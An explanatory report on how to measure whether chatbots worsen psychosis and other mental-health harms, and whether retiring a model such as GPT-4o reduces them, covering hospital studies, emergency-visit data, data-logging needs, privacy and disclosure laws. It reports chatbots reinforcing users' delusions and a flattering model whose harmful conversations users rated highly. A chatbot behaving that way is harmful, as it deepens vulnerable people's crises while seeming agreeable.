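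Bergson and colleagues found that 0.013% of patients, over more than three years, had both a psychosis diagnosis and a note about a chatbot making it worse. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages in a single week showed signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence because the two sources counted different things over different periods.

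A Danish team that includes Østergaard had already searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, or 0.07%. That is five times the share at Vanderbilt, but the Danish figure also includes suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems. Delusions accounted for 11 of the 38 cases, or 0.02% of patients, which is much closer to the Vanderbilt share.

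The Danish records stop in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so they don't cover the replacement. They could serve as a baseline if the team ran the same search on later notes. Both studies probably miss many cases, because neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots.

### Flat emergency-visit figures

A commenter on Transformer's *A roundup of AI psychosis stories* doubts that chatbots are causing much psychosis, and points out that mental health visits to American emergency departments have stayed flat. The commenter argues that we would see this if people who were going to have a breakdown anyway happened to have it while talking to an AI, and reporters then turned these cases into a panic.

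*Mental Health-Related Emergency Department Visits* reports data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a rate per 100,000 emergency visits of all kinds. In April 2026, the rate was 5,328 for mental health and 408 for schizophrenia and related disorders, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Mental health ED visits on the rise in 2026* (2026). If Americans make about 150 million emergency visits a year, these rates correspond to roughly 666,000 and 51,000 visits a month.

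The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a rough estimate of one case of AI psychosis per 100,000 people a year by a strict definition and one per 10,000 by a loose one. The figures in the table come from applying both rates to 340 million Americans and assuming one emergency visit per case, which is surely too high.

| Definition | Cases a month | As a share of schizophrenia-related visits | As a share of all mental health visits |
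|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 280 | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Loose | 2,800 | 6% | 0.4% |

Between January and April 2026, the schizophrenia-related rate fell by 1% and the overall mental health rate rose by 4%. Under the strict definition, all the chatbot cases in the country would be too few to distinguish from changes of this size. Under the loose definition, they might be visible in the schizophrenia series if they had all appeared at once, but they would have built up over years as more people began using chatbots.

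The effect of a change of model would be even harder to detect. If the schizophrenia-related rate typically varies by 2% from month to month, comparing the six months before a change with the six months after it could reliably detect a shift of about 3%, or roughly 1,600 visits a month. A new model that halved the number of chatbot cases would prevent 140 visits a month by the strict definition and 1,400 by the loose one. Nobody could expect this method to detect the effect of GPT-4o's final retirement. Even if 900,000 people worldwide were still using it and one in 1,000 of them became psychotic each year, which is ten times the loose estimate, there would be only 75 cases a month across many countries.

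The flat figures count against a very large effect. If chatbots were sending an extra 10,000 Americans a month to emergency departments with psychosis, schizophrenia-related visits would be about a fifth higher, which would be a noticeable increase. But the figures are not enough to distinguish the commenter's explanation from a real increase of a few hundred cases. They also wouldn't include cases where a chatbot made an existing illness worse without leading to an extra visit, which matters because Bergson and colleagues judged that most of their cases involved existing symptoms.

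Other influences on the totals are much stronger than any plausible effect of chatbots. The mental health share of emergency visits was higher during the pandemic than before or after it. A bad flu season can lower that share without any change in mental health, because it adds other patients to the total. HealthDay's *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* reports that the share of visits for suspected suicide attempts fell by 7.0% over those years. ChatGPT spread across the country in the same period, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused the fall, just as a flat trend in another measure doesn't rule out that they cause psychosis. Some cases may also be missed in schizophrenia counts, since those like Østergaard's patient would probably appear under bipolar disorder instead.

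### How attention changes the count

The number of recorded cases depends on how many people are looking for them. Newspapers published many stories about chatbot delusions between June and August 2025, just before and during GPT-4o's replacement. Families who read them had a new explanation for a relative's behaviour and somewhere to report it. The stories may also have helped some people recover. The former prison officer read about another Canadian with a similar experience around the time he began to question his own.

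Clinicians' awareness of the problem can also affect how many cases they record. Østergaard, of Aarhus University, attributes part of the rise in Danish notes about chatbots to greater awareness among staff. Clinicians in Nashville searched Vanderbilt's records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A hospital that investigates because it has seen a cluster will tend to find a higher rate than a hospital chosen at random.

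A few interested clinicians can account for many of the cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. If they are among the 28 in the hospital's study, one psychologist's patients make up a quarter of the total. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that a third of mental health professionals had encountered AI psychosis. However, the survey's 97 responses came from a society for people interested in digital psychiatry, who are probably more likely than most to ask patients about their chatbot use.

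Lawsuits may bias case counts towards the models they name. Once complaints and headlines name GPT-4o, lawyers and families have a reason to check whether it was involved, while someone harmed by a less notorious chatbot may never connect the harm to it. This would raise GPT-4o's share of known cases even if every model were equally risky.

Growing awareness after August 2025 could hide an improvement by prompting more people to report cases. If reporters move on and the lawsuits settle, fewer people will come forward, and a company could wrongly credit its new model for the drop in reports.

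Counting medical notes that mention harmless chatbot use can partly check whether a rise in notes about harmful use reflects a rise in harm. Suppose that at one hospital, both kinds of notes double from 10 to 20 a year. More chatbot use or more questions from clinicians would explain both increases. If only the notes about harmful use had doubled, a real rise in harm would be more likely. It still wouldn't be certain, because a clinician who has just read about AI psychosis is more likely to record a delusional conversation than a harmless one.

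## The data a valid comparison needs

Case reports and public posts can show that people came to harm, but only a chatbot company's own records can show how often its users had harmful conversations before and after it withdrew a model. The company has to start collecting most of these records months before the withdrawal, because it can't recreate them later.

### Eight kinds of record

| Record | Error it prevents |
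|---|---|
| The model the user selected and the model that wrote each reply | Blaming or crediting the old model for replies that routing sent elsewhere |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its safeguards, with dates | Crediting the withdrawal with the effect of another change |
| A stable code for each user in place of a name | Counting one person's repeated crises as several people's |
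| Each user's start date, plan, region and earlier type of use | Mistaking a composition change for an effect of the model |
| Numbers of active users, conversations and messages | Mistaking growth for a rise in risk |
| Samples of conversations from before the change | Having no baseline, or one scored by different rules |
| Versions of the classifier and taxonomy, with human-labelled checks from both periods | Mistaking a new classifier, or a new tone, for a change in harm |
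| Dates when users left and returned, and a survey of where they went | Counting displacement as prevention |

The first row needs two entries for every reply, the model the user selected and the model that replied. If the company logs only the selected model, it will attribute some of GPT-5's replies to GPT-4o, and if it logs only the model that replied, it can't tell which users had chosen GPT-4o and then had their messages rerouted. Researchers who rely on donated chats may have neither entry, as was the case for nine of the 19 people in the Stanford-led study of chat logs.

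For some safeguards, a valid comparison needs the date they took effect on each account. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had begun rolling out in August. According to Geo News, the nonprofit found that parents often got late alerts or none when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts could take hours to become active after a parent linked an account, so most of the testing might have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. A log of when alerts became active on each account would resolve the dispute by showing which tests ran after that time.

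OpenAI should also record whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was on, because with memory, two people using the same model could get different replies to the same message. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that memory could help the model understand how and why someone was struggling.

### Conversations that no longer exist

In Anthropic's study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues had a random sample from one week in December 2025. Because the company hadn't kept a baseline, they had to measure the earlier trend from user-rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for longer.

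Conversations that users rate differ from those they don't, and the difference can change with the model. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users evidently liked many of these conversations, so a less flattering model might get fewer ratings on conversations of this kind.

Suppose 1,000 in every million conversations are harmful, both before and after a model is replaced, and users rate 1% of the other conversations. They rate 2% of the harmful ones with the old, flattering model and 1% with the new model. For every million conversations, the rated sample contains 20 harmful conversations out of 10,010 before the change and 10 out of 10,000 afterwards. The measured rate halves, from 0.2% to 0.1%, although the true rate is the same.

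Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude drew on an earlier random sample of about 4.46 million chats, from a period beginning in April. But that study defined its categories differently from the December study, so its results can't serve as a baseline. To measure a trend, a company has to score both samples with the same classifier, so it must either keep the text or choose the classifier before the text is deleted.

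Users who leave after a bad experience may delete their accounts and every conversation in them. If the company scores the "before" period only after the withdrawal, any conversations deleted by then will be missing from it.

### The conflict with privacy

The conversations that matter most to such a study are among the most private people have. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them.

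The company could reduce the intrusion by keeping labels and discarding the text. Each week, it would run its classifier on conversations before they are deleted and save one line per user: a code, the number of conversations, the models that replied, and the number of harmful conversations detected. For 240,000 users over 32 weeks, this would produce a small file of fewer than 8 million lines.

If the classifier turns out to be poor, nobody can rescore the conversations from their labels alone, so the company still needs some full conversations for human checks, preferably from users who have agreed to this. The labels are also sensitive. A record that a user was suicidal in the second week of March is health information even without a name, and the company could trace it to the person as long as it keeps the key linking codes to accounts. It should store the key separately and destroy it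 on a date set in advance.

Outsiders can also ask questions about conversations without seeing them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the team received only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy, but the teams were free to publish results that embarrassed it.

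Because the teams couldn't read the conversations, they had trouble noticing labelling errors. They tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, but it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns particularly about questions on harm. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The instructions Claude is given for naming categories also slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

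Such a tool can compare two periods. Anthropic gave METR a sample of coding conversations from before and after a Claude model release so that METR could compare use. But each study draws its own random sample, and Anthropic doesn't yet support research that follows the same users over time. Researchers using the tool therefore can't tell whether the same people appear in both periods, or what happened to anyone who left.

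Samples of 250,000 conversations are also small for rare harms. If half came from before a model change and half from after, and 0.076% of conversations were severe, as in the December study of Claude, the earlier half would contain about 95 severe cases. The comparison could reliably detect only a fall of about 37% or more. If 0.1% of the conversations were with the retired model, the whole sample would contain 250 of them, and about two would be severe even at ten times the usual rate.

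Anthropic would drop a category that small, because it sets a minimum number of users and conversations to stop anyone from identifying individuals. It plans to raise the minimums substantially after an outside audit. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published categories and failed, though they linked one category to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums will make identification harder, but they will also hide more of the rare events that a withdrawal study has to count.

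A company could get around some of these limits by asking users for consent. Anthropic's privacy terms for its interview studies allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and to analyse one person's answers from several studies together. A company could recruit a similar panel months before retiring a model, ask about members' well-being several times, and get permission to follow their conversations. Members could also donate their chats with other companies' products, which the company could not otherwise see.

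Volunteers may differ from other users, and they may write differently when they know that researchers are watching. But a panel recruited early would include people for whom nothing goes wrong, which avoids the worst selection problem in existing donated logs. The Human Line Project, which holds the largest collection outside the companies according to Mills Rodrigo, receives chats from people after something has gone wrong.

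### A protocol for an imagined retirement

In this invented example, a company plans to retire a model that 240,000 people still select. Six months before the announcement, it begins scoring these users' conversations every week and saving the labels. It also asks a sample of these users for permission to keep some full conversations. These data give the company a trend to compare with later weeks and a record of how each person normally uses the chatbot.

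Before the announcement, the company writes down what it will estimate and files the plan with an outside research group. The study covers everyone who used the old model in the previous four weeks. The outcome is whether a person has at least one harmful conversation, with any company's chatbot, in the six weeks after the first removals. The main result is the share of people who have one after losing the model minus the share who have one while keeping it. The plan also fixes the classifier, the taxonomy, the threshold for flagging a conversation and the publication date.

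The company then announces the retirement to everyone and, two weeks later, removes the model from a randomly chosen half of its users. The other half keep it for six more weeks. Both halves have the same routing and crisis safeguards. Six weeks is a compromise, since the company would learn more from a longer comparison but would also keep people longer on a model it suspects of harming them. The outside group reviews severe cases every week and can end the comparison early if either half is doing clearly worse.

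Both halves hear the announcement at the same time, so the comparison leaves out any distress it causes. The company estimates that distress separately by comparing the two weeks of notice with the earlier trend. If the company has to update the replacement model during the six weeks, it does so without delaying for the study, records the date, and reports the weeks before and after the update separately.

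If 3% of people would have a harmful conversation over six weeks with the old model, groups of 120,000 are large enough to detect a relative fall of about 6% in that rate, assuming accurate labels. To check the labels, clinicians read flagged and unflagged conversations from both groups without being told which group each conversation came from.

Finally, the company surveys 3,000 people from each group, including those who have stopped using its chatbot. With their permission, it links their answers to its own labels so that it doesn't count anyone twice. For respondents who agree, researchers also run the frozen classifier on their chats with other chatbots, because people may not recognise that a conversation was harmful.

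| Result after six weeks | Lost the model at once | Kept it for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Stopped using the company's chatbot | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| Had a harmful conversation on it | 2,160 | 3,600 |
| Had one only on another service (survey estimate) | 1,140 | 525 |
| **All people affected** | **3,300 (2.75%)** | **4,125 (3.44%)** |

The company's own logs show a fall of 40%, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 43%. Including other services reduces the estimated fall to 20% and widens the interval to about 7% to 31%, because the extra cases come from a survey of a few thousand people. The second estimate is the relevant one for the question in the plan.

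The company publishes these results as both rates and counts, broken down by when people joined, their plan, their region and how they used the chatbot before the announcement. It leaves out groups so small that someone could be identified. It also reports the total number of users and of harmful conversations across the whole chatbot, so readers can see whether growth in users has outweighed the improvement.

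After the sixth week, nobody has the old model, so the randomised comparison ends. The company follows both groups for another six months to look for delayed effects, but it has to treat these later results as before-and-after evidence. It publishes on the agreed date even if the retirement made no difference or did harm. The outside group holds a copy of the plan and the results and can publish them if the company doesn't.

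### What the companies publish

No company has published a study like this. OpenAI has published its distress estimates only once, in October 2025. Anthropic has published data from one week of random conversations, a trend based on rated conversations, and the aggregate data from its pilot with outside researchers. Sharma and colleagues also released their classifier's instructions, so other companies could apply the same definitions to their own traffic.

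In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Signals, a series with quarterly updates on how much people use ChatGPT, where they live, and what they use it for at work and elsewhere (OpenAI, 2026). It doesn't cover distress or harmful replies. Signals also leaves out people who have declared that they are under 18 and people who have opted out of training, so a distress series built the same way would omit some of the users of most concern.

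Signals protects users by setting minimum group sizes and using differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to each statistic. Noise that typically shifted a count by 50 people would make no practical difference to a weekly total of 1.2 million but would make a count of 30 useless. Following the same people for many weeks requires more noise for the same protection, because each person affects more of the published figures.

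Smoothing such a series can also make a sudden drop look like a gradual trend. OpenAI, for example, shows the age of users as a 28-day moving average. If harmful conversations fell by 20% on the day a model was retired, a 28-day average would show a fall of only 5% a week later and take four weeks to show all of it. Daily or weekly figures would avoid this.

In its first report on teenagers, published on 7 October 2026, OpenAI said that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many chats end within any given five minutes without a reminder, so this figure alone doesn't show the reminder's effect. If 48% ended after a reminder and 45% would have ended without one, the reminder raised the share by only 3 percentage points. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a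 random share of conversations.

OpenAI also reported that users with the teen version sent more messages about education. The version arrived in August, just before many schools reopened, so a comparison with the same users' earlier messages would partly measure the effect of the start of term.

Steven Adler, who led safety research projects and products at OpenAI until late 2024, has called for AI companies to disclose more about chatbots and mental health. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a post in which he also warned that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Publishing figures on a fixed schedule would limit this. Suppose a company measures a rate every quarter, the true rate never changes, and chance moves each measurement by about 5%. If the company publishes only the best of four quarters, that figure will on average be about 5% better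 than the true rate, an advantage that publishing all four would remove.

### Who can see more than the public

Transluce has had some of the closest outside access to data on mental health conversations. Its public dataset, MHUsage, describes how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, but it contains only anonymised patterns, so researchers can't use it to follow the same people through a model change. Transluce also published a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which other researchers can use as a starting point for negotiating access.

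In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and says they will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot is much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

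According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review could reveal weaknesses in the tests OpenAI runs before replacing a model, but it would not measure the effect of retiring one. Six weeks is too short to collect a baseline and follow users afterwards, unless OpenAI already has the records and lets the assessors use them. The pilot is more useful as a precedent, because it puts independent researchers where they could check such records without copying them.

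Everyone else has to test the product from outside, which doesn't require the company's permission. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the full version of the Common Sense Media study, used more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the teen version's launch, so it had a baseline for comparison. It found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, and that others got worse. But tests with chosen prompts can't show how often real teenagers encounter these failures.

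### Legal reporting duties

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and requires reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, as Mills Rodrigo notes. Under the law as enacted in 2025, operators must report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts.

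These reports won't provide usable data for judging a withdrawal. The first will cover 2026, so it will have no baseline from before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and its single annual total will combine the weeks before GPT-4o's retirement in February with the months after. Referrals are also a poor measure of harm, because the count can rise when a model's replies improve. If a million users express suicidal thoughts and the old model refers half of them to a crisis line, the company reports 500,000 referrals. If a better model refers 80%, the company reports 800,000.

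The reports would be much more useful if they included monthly figures, the number of active users, the number of people who showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the dates of model and classifier changes. The state would also have to define those signs precisely. epocrates points out that legal duties of care depend on what counts as a mental health conversation.

Other states' laws provide less data. New York's law lacks comparable reporting requirements, and laws passed in Washington and Oregon in 2026 focus on telling users they are talking to an AI and on protecting minors. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington's law, told Mills Rodrigo that he would like the large companies to be more transparent so lawmakers can make better-informed decisions.

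### Why companies hold back

Some of the companies' caution is reasonable. Detailed data could expose individuals or teach people how to get around safeguards. Anthropic removed or edited 2% to 3% of the open-ended categories in its pilot, mostly for the second reason. It also found the pilot slow and expensive, because staff reviewed every category before sharing it. If people think strangers are studying their conversations, some may stop telling a chatbot that they are suicidal, and then the chatbot can't direct them to help.

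They also have self-interested reasons. OpenAI is defending lawsuits over GPT-4o, and a careful study showing that the model made harmful conversations more common could become evidence against the company. A company that measures harm and publishes the result may also look worse than a competitor that never checks. Journalists quickly turned OpenAI's percentages into counts of people in crisis, while companies that published nothing had no such numbers to explain. A legal duty that applied to every large chatbot would remove the disadvantage of publishing first.

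Privacy concerns are strongest for conversations, records of individuals and figures for very small groups. They are a weak reason to withhold a weekly rate for all users. For ChatGPT, that rate could describe more than a million people, and OpenAI already publishes privacy-protected statistics about how people use the chatbot.
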